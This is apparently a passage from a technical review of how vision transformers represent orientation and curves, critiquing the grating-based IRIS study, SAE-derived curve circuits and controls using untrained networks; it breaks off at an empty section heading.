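The filters in a patch embedding can look like noise even in a network that detects edges well. Instead of inspecting the filters, researchers can show the network stripes at many angles and record how its units respond. Neuroscientists have long tested visual cells this way, and *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) applied the method to convolutional networks. Vaishnavi Mohan and colleagues used it on eight families of vision transformers in *IRIS* (August 2026).

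### Stripes wider than a patch

Each test image in *IRIS* is a grating under a round Gaussian envelope, at full contrast. The gratings have 36 angles, 5° apart, four phases and five stripe widths, which makes 720 images. The coarsest grating has one cycle per image. The finest depends on the patch width P:

f_max = 0.75 · P/2 cycles per image

For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives the following limits:

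| Patch width | Highest frequency | Period of the finest stripes | Period in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 5.25 cycles per image | 43 pixels | 3.0 |
| 16 pixels | 6 cycles per image | 37 pixels | 2.3 |
| 32 pixels | 12 cycles per image | 19 pixels | 0.6 |

In a model with 16-pixel patches, even the finest grating completes less than half a cycle within one patch. Each patch therefore contains only a gradual change between light and dark, and the stripes appear only across several patches. A Gabor filter with two or three stripes inside a patch, like those in the first layer of a convolutional network, would barely respond. As printed, the test measures orientation across patches and reveals little about fine detail within one.

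This conclusion assumes that spatial frequency is measured in cycles per image. The text gives that unit, the grating formula uses coordinates normalised to the image, and the appendices give no other unit. Even if those coordinates run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the finest period is 19 pixels, still wider than the 16-pixel patch. But the paper also says that the upper limit stays below the "patch-wise Nyquist frequency". A Nyquist frequency is that of the finest stripes a grid of samples can represent, and for the pixels inside a patch P pixels wide, it is P/2 cycles per patch. If the software used cycles per patch, the finest stripes for a 16-pixel patch would have a period of under three pixels, and the test would measure the detail that it otherwise misses.

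The formula also produces finer stripes for models with larger patches. Mohan's team compares OpenCLIP B/16 with B/32 to isolate the effect of patch size, but the two models receive different gratings, so the comparison varies both patch size and stripe width. The problem is small for the other models, whose patches are 14 or 16 pixels wide.

### Three kinds of unit

The team recorded activations at nine relative depths, from 0 for the first block to 1 for the last, which puts networks with different numbers of blocks on one scale. In a 24-block network, for example, relative depth 0.25 is the seventh block. The shallowest recording comes after the first block, where attention has already mixed information between patches, so none of the results describe the patch embedding on its own.

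*IRIS* uses three kinds of unit: the raw coordinates of the residual stream as a baseline, MLP neurons to follow one network through training, and SAE features to count oriented units.

The researchers trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features for every model and block, using 256 randomly rotated photographs. They kept all settings the same so that the counts would be comparable, but identical settings do not guarantee equally sparse features. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations' size, while the sparsity penalty grows in proportion to it, so the same penalty has a stronger effect in a model with small activations. This could explain some of the differences between models. An SAE might also produce oriented features that the network itself does not use, and testing for this requires separate controls.

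### What averaging over patches removes

The team averages each unit's response over all patches, leaving one number per image. This makes the results easier to compare, but it removes all information about position. It can also remove orientation signals. Suppose a unit is a purely linear filter with response strength a. On a wide grating, its response in the patch at position p is

r(p) = a · cos(2πf·p + φ)

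where f now also carries the direction of the stripes. The response is positive in some patches and negative in others, and over a whole number of cycles the average is zero. A perfect bank of linear edge filters would then seem to have no orientation tuning at all. If a nonlinear function first sets the negative values to zero, the average is a/π, and the tuning survives.

The envelope makes the cancellation incomplete, especially for broad stripes, and the paper does not state the envelope's width. Averaging still favours units that apply a nonlinear step first, such as SAE features and MLP neurons. Raw coordinates have no such step, although they contain the output of earlier ones. A low score for raw coordinates in the first block may therefore mean that the orientation signal is still mostly linear.

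The 2018 study of convolutional networks also averaged over positions. Averaging suits tests of whether a layer contains orientation information anywhere in the image. It is less suitable for finding the equivalent of a convolutional filter, because the next layer uses the filter's response at each position.

After averaging over patches, the team combines the four phases:

r̄(θ, f) = √( ¼ Σ r(θ, φ, f)² )

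If a unit's response varies with phase as a cosine of amplitude a, the four squares add up to 2a² whatever phase the unit prefers, and r̄ is a/√2. The tuning curve therefore depends on the angle of the stripes but not on their phase.

Each unit has five curves, one per stripe width, and *IRIS* keeps the most selective one. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023), a study of model cells for the primary visual cortex (V1), instead uses the stripe width that produces the strongest response. The difference matters because a unit can be highly selective for stripes it barely responds to. Keeping the most selective of five curves also raises the average selectivity.

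### How selective a single unit is

The orientation selectivity index (OSI) treats each response as an arrow. Its length is the size of the response, and it points at twice the angle of the grating, because a grating turned by 180° looks the same as before. The index divides the length of the summed arrows by the sum of their lengths:

OSI = |Σₖ r̃(θₖ) e^(2iθₖ)| / Σₖ r̃(θₖ)

where r̃ is the tuning curve after subtracting its lowest value. The index is 0 if the arrows cancel and 1 if the unit responds at only one angle.

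For example, a unit might have responses of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Each response becomes an arrow at twice its orientation, so the arrows point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The two arrows of length 0.5 cancel, which leaves a sum of length 1. Dividing this by the total response of 2 gives an OSI of 0.5.

A more traditional index compares the response at the preferred angle with the response at the perpendicular angle. For the same unit, that index is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, showed that the arrow version is more reliable when responses are noisy. For a simulated cell with no orientation preference and added noise, the traditional index came out at 0.58, while the arrow version stayed small. They also note that the arrow version mixes tuning width with the strength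 of the perpendicular response, so a cell with a broad tuning curve scores lower even if it never responds at the perpendicular angle.

Subtracting the lowest response can still make a weakly tuned unit look selective. A unit with responses of 10, 9.5, 9 and 9.5 also has an OSI of 0.5, although its response changes by only 10%. Without the subtraction, its OSI would be 1/38, or about 0.03. Mohan's team justifies the subtraction by saying that activations can be negative, but the curves that combine the four phases never are. The OSI in *IRIS* therefore describes the shape of a unit's tuning curve, not how strongly its response depends on orientation.

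The index also misses some units whose responses depend on angle. If a unit responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes but not to diagonal ones, its arrows cancel and its OSI is 0. InceptionV1's hatched-texture units, whose responses repeat every 90°, could fail the test for this reason.

### Counting the selective units

The orientation recruitment score (ORS) is the fraction of units whose OSI is higher than chance would explain. To estimate chance, the researchers shuffle the angle labels on all five of a unit's curves, compute the five OSI values and keep the highest. They repeat this B times. The p-value is

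p = (1 + number of shuffles with an OSI at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

and a unit counts as selective if p is below 0.05. Taking the highest of five values in every shuffle is a good precaution, because the real unit also had five chances.

If the order of the responses were random, about 5% of units would still pass. For a dictionary of 2,048 features, that is about 102 false positives per block, and the team does not correct for them. A small ORS, or a small difference between two models, could therefore come from chance. The actual number may be lower, because a feature that does not respond to gratings has a flat curve and can never pass. The results figure marks blocks with fewer than 20 significant units, well below 102, so many features probably do not respond to gratings. If so, the ORS also depends on how many of the dictionary's features do respond.

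A more serious weakness of the shuffle test is that it destroys the smoothness of real tuning curves. Two gratings 5° apart look almost the same, so a unit responds similarly to both. A curve shaped like 1 + cos 2θ has an OSI of 0.5, while only 5% of the shuffled maxima would exceed about 0.26. The index ignores the size of the variation, so such a curve passes even if the response changes by only 1%. A network with random weights also has smooth tuning curves, and many of its units can pass. Comparison with an untrained network is therefore more informative than the shuffle test.

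### How sharp the tuning is

For the units that pass, the team fits a bell-shaped curve that wraps around the circle of angles:

r(θ) = b + A · exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ_pref) − 1])

Here b is the floor, A the height and θ_pref the preferred angle. The concentration κ is larger for narrower curves. The bandwidth is the distance from the peak to the angle at which the response has fallen halfway to the floor. Setting the exponential to one half gives

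half-width = ½ arccos(1 − ln 2/κ)

With κ = 2, the expression in brackets is 1 − 0.347 = 0.653. Its arccosine is about 49°, so the half-width is about 25°.

The half-width formula works for κ down to (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, but *IRIS* states that it fails below ln 2, about 0.69, and assigns units below that threshold a half-width of 90°. At κ = 0.5, for example, the formula gives 56°. The error makes some broadly tuned units look broader than they are, though *IRIS* reports that few units are affected.

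Most models have half-widths between 15° and 40°, which the team describes as similar to V1. The comparison uses *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, in which Ringach, Shapley and Hawken measured individual cells in macaque monkeys. It is valid only if both studies measure the width at the same height on the tuning curve. For example, *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* measures it at 70.7% of the peak instead of half, which gives the curve with κ = 2 and a floor of zero a half-width of 17°. The 15° to 40° range is also easy to reach, because a plain cosine curve has a half-width of 45° and any somewhat narrower peak falls within the range.

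The fits also give each unit's preferred angle, but *IRIS* does not report how these angles are distributed. The ORS could be just as high if most selective units preferred horizontal or vertical stripes, so the study provides evidence that oriented units exist, but not that they form rotated families.

### Orientation in the layer as a whole

The representational similarity score (RSS) does not depend on the choice of units. For each pair of gratings i and j, the team compares the average activation vectors aᵢ and aⱼ:

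D_act = 1 − (aᵢ · aⱼ)/(‖aᵢ‖ ‖aⱼ‖)

It then divides the difference between the two angles by 90°, so that identical angles have a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones a distance of 1. The RSS is the correlation between these two distances over all 258,840 pairs. A high RSS means the layer gives similar representations to gratings at similar angles, whatever their phase and stripe width.

A high RSS does not require a family of rotated units, because two numbers, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, are enough to produce a score of 0.99. A layer can also represent orientation precisely and still have a low RSS if it represents something else as well. Suppose that half of the variation in D_act comes from orientation and the other half, independently, from stripe width. The RSS is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, although the layer represents the angle perfectly.

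The team confirmed this with a second test, in which a linear model predicted the angle from the activations. In every network and at every depth, it explained more than 95% of the variation on gratings it was not trained on. Even layers with a low RSS therefore contain the angle, but they organise their activations mainly by other properties.

This second test is fairly easy, however. If the researchers assigned gratings to the test set at random, nearly every test grating had a neighbour in the training set with the same phase and stripe width and an angle only 5° away, so the linear model could succeed by interpolating. Leaving all gratings of one stripe width out of the training set would show whether the linear model had found a general representation of orientation.

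### Differences between training objectives

The main comparison in *IRIS* uses one large model for each training method, plus a second model from the DINO family. All have 24 blocks and about 300 million parameters.

| Model | What it learns to do | How RSS changes with depth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Match images with their text | Rises, then falls |
| DeiT III | Predict image labels | Rises, then falls |
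| DINOv2, DINOv3 | Give consistent outputs for different views of an image, without labels | Stays high to a relative depth of about 0.6 |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches | Still rising in the last block |
| AIMv2 | Predict image and text content in sequence | Peaks at about 0.1, then collapses |

The counts of selective units follow a similar pattern, with most in the early layers. MAE keeps the most in its deeper layers, and AIMv2 loses them earliest. DINOv3 has more selective units than DINOv2, but their tuning is broader.

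Mohan's team compares the usual rise and fall in orientation selectivity with the primate visual system, where selectivity is weak in the retina, strongest in V1 and weaker in later areas. MAE does not follow this pattern. Its task offers a plausible explanation, since a model that reconstructs missing patches needs the angles of edges right up to its output, while one that only predicts a label can discard them earlier. This reasoning does not explain AIMv2, which also learns to predict image content but loses its orientation structure first.

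These models also differ in their training data. OpenCLIP learned from the roughly two billion captioned images of LAION-2B, while MAE learned from the far smaller ImageNet. To examine the role of data, the team compared three models that learn to match images with text. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP use the same loss function but different collections of web images. SigLIP 2 differs from OpenCLIP in its data, loss function and patch size. The team concludes from these curves that the training method has the strongest effect, "not data or architecture".

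The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the control varies the data within only one training method, and all three datasets are large collections of captioned web images. It does not show what would happen if MAE were trained on LAION-2B or if OpenCLIP's method were used on ImageNet. The paper also does not measure how far the three curves differ. The contrast between MAE and DeiT III is better evidence for the role of the training method, because both were trained on ImageNet photographs and their curves end very differently. But the team tested only one large model for each of the training methods behind DeiT III, MAE and AIMv2, and had no repeated training runs to show how much the curves vary by chance.

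The team also links orientation structure to performance across tasks. It froze six of the large models, added a simple output layer for each of nine tasks, and scored the models on each task from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. DINOv3 had the highest average, 0.92, followed by DINOv2 with 0.63 and SigLIP 2 with 0.57. DeiT III, MAE and AIMv2 averaged 0.38, 0.36 and 0.23. The two DINO models fit the idea that lasting orientation structure is useful, but MAE keeps this structure longest and still does poorly. The team explains this by arguing that MAE never moves on to representing the content of the image. With only six models, it is hard to tell whether that explanation is correct or was chosen to fit the results.

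*IRIS* also claims that the best block from which to start fine-tuning is almost exactly at the depth where the frozen model's RSS peaks. This held for six models when results were averaged over nine tasks. RSS also predicted the best starting block better than eight other measures, including equivariance scores, but *IRIS* did not test this ranking for statistical significance.

### Model size and training time

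The team compared models with 22 million to over a billion parameters. Within most families, the RSS curves for different sizes nearly coincided once aligned by relative depth. AIMv2 was the exception, and its curve changed a great deal from one size to the next. All AIMv2 models have 24 blocks and differ only in width, the number of entries in each token. The team concludes that adding blocks preserves the features at a given relative depth, whereas widening the blocks changes what the network represents.

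Width alone cannot explain the behaviour of AIMv2. In the same paper, the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 differ in width but both have 12 blocks, as do those of DeiT III, and the two curves within each family nearly coincide. Something specific to AIMv2 or its training must therefore contribute.

To see when orientation tuning develops, the team measured the MLP neurons of one model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, at each of its training checkpoints and compared them with those of an untrained copy. Many neurons in the untrained network already counted as selective, as one would expect from the smoothness of the curves. The square patches and image borders also contribute, because they make even a network with random weights respond differently to vertical and diagonal gratings.

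During training, early and middle layers gained orientation-selective neurons, and deeper layers lost them. The earliest layers reached their final state soon after training began, while the deeper ones continued to lose selectivity. This comparison is the strongest evidence in *IRIS* that vision transformers learn orientation tuning, because the architecture, stimuli and measurements are the same before and after training. It comes from one CLIP-style model with 14-pixel patches, so for now it applies only to that kind of network and to broad stripes.

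The comparison of training objectives would benefit from the same random-weight baseline. Without it, we can't tell how many of the selective units in MAE or DINOv3 come from training and how many would appear in an untrained model with the same architecture.

### The missing convolutional network

*IRIS* includes no convolutional network, so its results cannot show whether orientation tuning in vision transformers is weaker, later or broader than in InceptionV1. Running the same 720 gratings through InceptionV1 would be simple, and would also check the metrics, because researchers already know what its curve and line detectors detect.

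A smaller study, *Orientation Bias and Abstraction in Working Memory* (Bauer, Yizhar and Spitzer, 2025), partly fills the gap. It used pictures of rotated objects as input to six convolutional networks and two vision transformers. It measured how similar the activations were at different angles and compared the results with two theoretical patterns. In one, an object and its upside-down version count as the same orientation, as they do for a grating, and in the other, all 360° are distinct.

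Early and middle layers matched the first pattern. Only the deepest layers began to distinguish upright from inverted objects, and only in comparisons of the same object. Between different objects, the match with the first pattern was much weaker and the match with the second was not significant. How these networks represent orientation therefore depends partly on the object, which tests with gratings cannot show.

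Bauer and colleagues describe these results for the group of models as a whole. The results suggest that convolutional networks and vision transformers both broadly tend to represent orientation before direction. But the study included only two transformers and used objects instead of gratings, so it cannot show whether the two architectures contain similar numbers of oriented units or reach peak selectivity at similar depths.

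### Other tests of low-level vision

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, used stripes to compare image encoders with human vision. They tested 45 models, including versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and MAE, in nine experiments. In most of these, they presented a patterned image and a reference image and measured the angle between the two activation vectors:

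S = (1/π) · arccos[(F_T · F_R)/(‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖)]

F_T contains all the activations for the patterned image and F_R those for the reference. A value of 0 means the encoder does not distinguish the two images. Unlike *IRIS*, this method keeps the activations from every position, so signals from different patches do not cancel.

No model reproduced the human ability to detect faint patterns at different stripe widths. DINOv2 came closest to human results overall, while OpenCLIP's responses to faint stripes were irregular. Both did better on masking, where one pattern makes another harder to see. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few that are barely visible against a plain background, so models have more chances to learn about masking. A model's agreement with human vision was not clearly related to its size or its performance on other tasks.

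Their stimuli include the fine detail missing from the gratings in *IRIS*. In the main detection test, the stripes have periods from 120 pixels down to about 2 pixels, and many fit inside a single patch. In a separate test with clearly visible stripes, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP still responded well to the finest ones, so these encoders retain detail from within a patch. But the formula for the Gabor patterns has no rotation term, so all the stripes are vertical. The experiments measure sensitivity to stripe width and contrast and cannot show whether any unit prefers one angle to another.

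Two other studies rely on a model's answers instead of its activations. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed filtered noise to language models at different contrasts and asked whether they could see a pattern. They defined a model's threshold as the contrast at which it answered yes half the time. The correlation with human sensitivity across stripe widths ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the shape and the scale of the human sensitivity curve. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so a low score could come from the language part of the model even if its image encoder had registered the pattern.

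Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, fine-tuned a ViT-Base to predict the angle of a drawn line. The errors were lowest for horizontal lines, which Bahador compares with the human tendency to judge horizontal and vertical lines more accurately than diagonal ones. The output scale offers a simpler explanation, because it ran from −1 to 1 and put the horizontal angle of 180° at 0, in the middle. A model whose uncertain predictions fall near the middle will make its smallest errors there, whichever orientations its units respond to most strongly. The fine-tuning also taught the model to measure angles, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the features it had before fine-tuning.

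## Curve detectors and the circuits that build them in vision transformers

Unlike a grating, a curve changes orientation along its length, so a network has to combine several orientations in the right arrangement to detect it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (September 2025) gives the most detailed account of curve detection in transformers. It examines a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14.

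### Labelling 6,600 features

In 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues studied ViTs with feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. The 2025 study used real photographs instead, because earlier work had found optimised images harder to interpret in ViTs. In the early layers, however, a feature often responds to only a few patches of a photograph, sometimes just one, so the study shows the most strongly activating patches next to the whole images.

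The features come from TopK SAEs that the team trained on the residual stream at each layer, using ImageNet photographs. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, rather than penalising coefficient size.

For each layer, the team chose a dictionary size and a value of k that left less than 15% of the activations' variation unexplained. It then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

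In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 students from outside the field judged whether samples of SAE features and raw neurons were interpretable. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. This comparison is weak if the "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, as the setup suggests, because nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates meaningful.

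In all three models, the labels go from colours and lines in the early layers to objects in the late layers. The labels can't be used to count curve detectors, because the category "line" covers both straight and curved structures within a patch.

The patch grid limits what some early features can detect. Feature 5 in layer 0 (L0#5) responds to an L-shaped corner that lines up with the grid, but not to the same corner when it straddles several patches. A convolutional detector would respond to the corner in nearly any position. This difference is consistent with the expectation that a patch embedding needs separate filters for different offsets.

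### Tuning curves for drawn curves

To test the curve detectors, the team drew synthetic images in which each patch contains a curve, and varied the angle and the curvature. For each feature, it took the highest activation over all patches of an image, and then the highest over all images with the same angle:

R(θ) = max over c and t of z_t(θ, c)

Here θ is the angle, c the curvature and t the patch. Plotting R around a circle gives the radial tuning curve that Cammarata and colleagues used for InceptionV1.

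Each curve detector in what the team calls the ViT's second layer responded consistently at its own angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle. The team describes this as "a form of rotational equivariance". The result is evidence that the ViT has oriented curve features and that they may form a family, but it does not show whether the connecting weights rotate or whether the layer as a whole is equivariant.

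Taking the highest activation avoids the cancellation that averaging over patches can cause, but one unusual patch can determine the value. It also gives a single merged tuning curve to a feature that prefers tight curves at one angle and shallow ones at another. If every patch contains the same curve, as the description suggests, the image is a repeating pattern. Attention has already mixed information between patches by the second layer, so a feature could be responding partly to the repetition. Testing with a single curve on a blank background would rule this out.

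The curves may also be much smaller than those that InceptionV1's detectors prefer, which have a radius of around 60 pixels. Across a patch 16 pixels wide, such a curve departs from a straight line by only

16² / (8 × 60) ≈ 0.5 pixels

so it would look almost straight. A curve that is clearly visible inside one patch must bend far more tightly. The study does not give the radii it used, and the two networks' detectors could be tuned to quite different shapes.

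The claim that the features cover all angles rests on a plot. The team first identified curve detectors by inspection and then measured their tuning, and it gives no statistic for how evenly the preferred angles are spaced. Suppose there were ten detectors. With even spacing, every gap would be 36°. With ten random angles, the largest gap would average

360° × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10 ≈ 105°

Broad tuning curves could fill much of a gap that size, so even a random set might appear to cover the circle. Comparing the largest gap with this random baseline would be a simple test.

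A shuffle test like the one in *IRIS* could also check the individual features. It would have to use e^(iθ) in the selectivity index instead of e^(2iθ), because rotating a curve by 180° produces a different curve. It would also need an untrained network for comparison, because smooth tuning curves pass the test too easily.

### From colour contrast to a curve

The study's "residual replacement model" represents a ViT as a graph of SAE features. An edge between two features estimates how much the earlier one affects the output through the later one:

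I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here u and d are the activations of the earlier and later features, u′ is the median of u across the dataset, and m is the quantity to explain. For an object circuit, m is a class score. For a curve circuit, the team set m to the activation of a curve feature, selected the most important features in the layer before it, and repeated this back to layer 0.

The main example is L3#801, which detects the upper half of a round shape. Its circuit resembles the one in InceptionV1 at each step:

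| Step | Supervised ViT | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast to line | Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector, L1#299 | Contrast units feed line detectors |
| Line to curve | Line detectors feed a curve detector, L2#579 | Line detectors feed curve detectors |
| Curve to later curve | Curve and line detectors feed L3#801 | Earlier curve detectors feed later ones at the same angle |
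| Type of evidence | Estimates from gradients | Trained weights |

The study also gives one curve circuit for DINOv2, ending in L3#87, and one for CLIP, ending in L3#141. In both, lines at different angles combine into a curve. The three models learned from labels, unlabelled images and captions respectively, so the similarity does not seem to depend on one training method. But the study gives only one example per model, so we can't tell how typical these circuits are.

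In some object circuits, curves may help build features for letters and round objects. When the supervised ViT recognises a street sign, it represents the lettering as stripes in layer 0, diagonal lines in layer 1, a composition of curves in layer 2, and letters and numerals in layer 3. CLIP's circuit for a tennis ball has features for the ball's two sides and lower edge in layer 4 and a feature for round objects in layer 5.

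The team tested its object circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. One test measured how well a circuit alone reproduces the class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The result was 94.1% for the supervised ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with 27 to 30% for random circuits. When the team removed features in one layer, the activations of later features in the circuit fell by about 54% in all three models, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. These results support the general method, but the team reports no such scores for the curve circuits.

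A strong edge can also mean that the residual stream has carried a feature forward unchanged. The team checked for this in a Granny Smith apple circuit by comparing the features' dictionary directions. In most layers, the strongest edge joined two features with nearly the same direction. But between layers 3 and 4, two features had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a later feature, and their sum had a similarity of 0.62 with it, which suggests that the network had combined them. The same comparison for L3#801 would help to show whether the network builds this curve detector from its inputs or carries forward an existing curve feature.

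### Why these circuits cannot show rotating weights

In InceptionV1, the weights into a curve detector form a small picture of a curve, and that picture turns from one detector to the next. The ViT circuits contain no such picture, because the team added up the effects between all pairs of tokens:

I(u → d) = Σᵢ Σⱼ I(uᵢ → dⱼ)

ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens and one extra token, which gives 197² = 38,809 token pairs. Summing them makes the graph readable and the computation about 200 times faster, but it discards where each line lies relative to the curve.

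That information is essential for a curve detector. An arch has a rising diagonal on its left, a horizontal section at the top and a falling diagonal on its right. A bowl has the same three orientations, but the diagonals are swapped and the horizontal section is at the bottom. After the sum over patches, an arch detector and a bowl detector could have identical lists of inputs, although one curve is a half-turn of the other. The summed circuit for L3#801 therefore shows which kinds of line contribute to the curve, but not how they are arranged.

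Keeping the positions need not be expensive for a single feature. If m is the activation of one curve feature in one patch, a single backward pass through the network gives its gradient with respect to every earlier feature in every patch. Researchers could then rotate the image by 90°, which maps the square grid of patches onto itself, and check whether

I(a at i → b at j, in image x) ≈ I(T(a) at gi → T(b) at gj, in image gx)

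Here g rotates the image and the patch positions, and T(a) and T(b) are the members of the two families that detect the rotated patterns. The formula must include the image because attention weights depend on it. This rule would be the ViT's counterpart to the one Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1's weights. Smaller rotations would be harder to test because they do not map patches onto patches.

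### Could the autoencoder supply the edges itself?

A more serious doubt is whether the network learned the features these circuits start from. Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that an algorithm trained only to describe photographs with few active elements learned localised, oriented elements. An SAE applies much the same idea to activations. If an early layer preserves the pixels in some scrambled form, the SAE may recover those elements regardless of what the network has learned.

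This is easiest to see for a linear layer. Let p be the pixels of a patch, and suppose that p has a sparse description in terms of patterns gᵢ with coefficients cᵢ. If the layer multiplies p by a matrix M, then

p ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ gᵢ

x = Mp ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ (M gᵢ)

The vectors M gᵢ form a dictionary for the activations, with the same coefficients. If M only rotates the space, the reconstruction errors are also the same, so the best dictionary for the activations is a rotated copy of the best one for the pixels. Other matrices weight the errors differently, which changes the best dictionary. An untrained ViT first applies a random linear map to each patch, and its residual connections carry the result into later layers.

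The argument may extend to short curves. A TopK SAE can use only k features at a time, so representing a common curve with one feature, instead of two or three for straight segments, leaves room for other features. A large enough dictionary could therefore learn curved elements even from raw pixels. The radial tuning curves cannot rule this out, because each drawn curve lies within one patch.

If removing an edge feature changes the output, later layers use the information it carries. This doesn't show that the early layer learned to detect edges, because removing the feature deletes a visual pattern from the token, and any network that relies on that pattern will respond differently.

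*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does not report two controls that would help show whether training contributes to the curve detectors. One is an SAE trained on the raw pixel values of the patches, and the other is an SAE trained on the same layers of an untrained ViT. Both should use the same photographs, dictionary size and value of k as the SAE on the trained network, and go through the same tuning test. If all three SAEs produced similar curve detectors, the photographs and the SAE would be enough to explain them. If the SAE on the trained network produced many more of them, or much sharper ones, training must have contributed.

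Longer curves would give a stricter test. A quarter-circle with a radius of 60 pixels is about 94 pixels long, or roughly six patches, so an SAE on single raw patches never receives the whole curve. Researchers could compare a feature's response to the intact curve with its response to the same patches shuffled, which keeps every piece but destroys the shape. They would need to repeat the test on an untrained ViT, because its attention also mixes patches.

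### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the untrained-network control on language models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using the trained model, a version with its original random weights, and versions with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a lower bound, they also ran the trained model on random noise in place of its word embeddings.

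A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled SAE feature, and the team scored the explanation by how well it identified the text that activated the feature. In many settings, explanations of features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and far better than those from the noise version. Measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar for trained and random models. The gap between trained and random Pythia models narrowed as model size increased.

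The features themselves did differ. Those in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in deeper layers, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve sparse structure already in its input, or may even add to it, and they leave open which is right.

For ViTs, this suggests that human ratings of early features are weak evidence of learning. An edge inside a patch is comparable to a feature tied to a single word, since both are simple patterns in one input token. The street-sign circuit's later features, such as letters and numerals, are harder to explain this way. The comparison with language is only an analogy, and the result does not hold for every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers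 than from random ones. They point out that useful chess concepts need not be sparse in the input. Edges in photographs are sparse, so early vision is probably closer to the language case.

Some evidence for learned orientation tuning avoids the problem because it does not involve an SAE. *IRIS* found that selective MLP neurons became more common in OpenCLIP's early and middle layers during training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that early layers became sensitive to oriented edges after training, based on the similarity of whole activation patterns. Both results concern straight edges or stripes, so neither shows that a ViT learns a family of curve detectors.

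### How many detectors are there?

Gorton's 2024 SAE study filled some of the gaps in InceptionV1's curve family, and she could check her features against well-understood curve neurons. The ViT study lacked this advantage because every curve detector in the ViT comes from an SAE, and there is no established set of neurons to compare it with.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the number of curve features in InceptionV1 is a product of the method used to find them. The angle of a curve varies continuously around a circle. An ordinary SAE represents each feature by one direction, so it has to divide that circle into slices and assign a feature to each. Their alternative groups directions into blocks, and each block turns on or off as a whole. Within an active block, the coefficients can take any values, including negative ones.

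They gave each block 16 dimensions and found one that stayed active for curves at every angle. They then drew curves at angles θ and split the block's output m(θ) into waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)]

Each pair of vectors a_ω and b_ω spans a plane, in which the output circles ω times as the curve rotates once. The planes for ω = 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. In the ω = 2 plane, rotating a curve by 180° leaves its position unchanged, so this part of the representation encodes the curve's orientation but not which way it opens. Fel and colleagues suggest that detectors whose responses repeat every 180° use this part.

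If the path in each plane is a circle, rotating the curve by an angle α rotates the position in that plane by ωα. The block is then equivariant in the same way as the pair of brightness gradients described earlier.

This does not mean that InceptionV1's curve family is an illusion. A ring of evenly spaced neurons with identical bell-shaped tuning would also trace a closed path made up of such waves, and InceptionV1's ten neurons exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE. The argument is a bigger problem for the ViT's curve family because it consists entirely of SAE features. If the residual stream contains a continuous circle of curve angles, an SAE will tend to cover that circle with separate features. Their coverage of the angles would then be evidence that the ViT represents curve angle, but not that it contains distinct detectors.

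Fel and colleagues also trained their models on DINOv3, a vision transformer, but mainly on its final layer, so it remains open whether the early layers of a ViT contain a similar curve block. The list of features can also change with the SAE's random starting weights, which is another reason not to treat it as fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found only 30% overlap between runs with different starting weights in one language-model example, and TopK SAEs were especially sensitive.

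### Early features during training

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a ViT-Tiny through 300 training passes over ImageNet. They trained an SAE for each layer and checkpoint they examined, then matched features by how similarly they ranked the same images. They counted a feature as having "migrated" if the layer where it was easiest to detect shifted by more than one.

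Most feature migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any layer and checkpoint. Features in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers, while shallow-layer features often persisted for a long time.

Järve and colleagues measure something different from *IRIS*, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In *IRIS*, the earliest layers were the first to reach their final state. Järve and colleagues classify a feature as stable only if it stays concentrated near one layer. An edge feature that forms in the first layer and then passes through the residual stream could appear in many layers, and so count as spread out instead of stable.

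The study's SAEs also cover only the extra token that represents the whole image, where edges and curves in individual patches may never appear in a recognisable form. The study therefore cannot show when curve detectors appear during training. The same method could do so if researchers applied it to patch tokens and tested each checkpoint with drawn curves.

### Cross-layer transcoders

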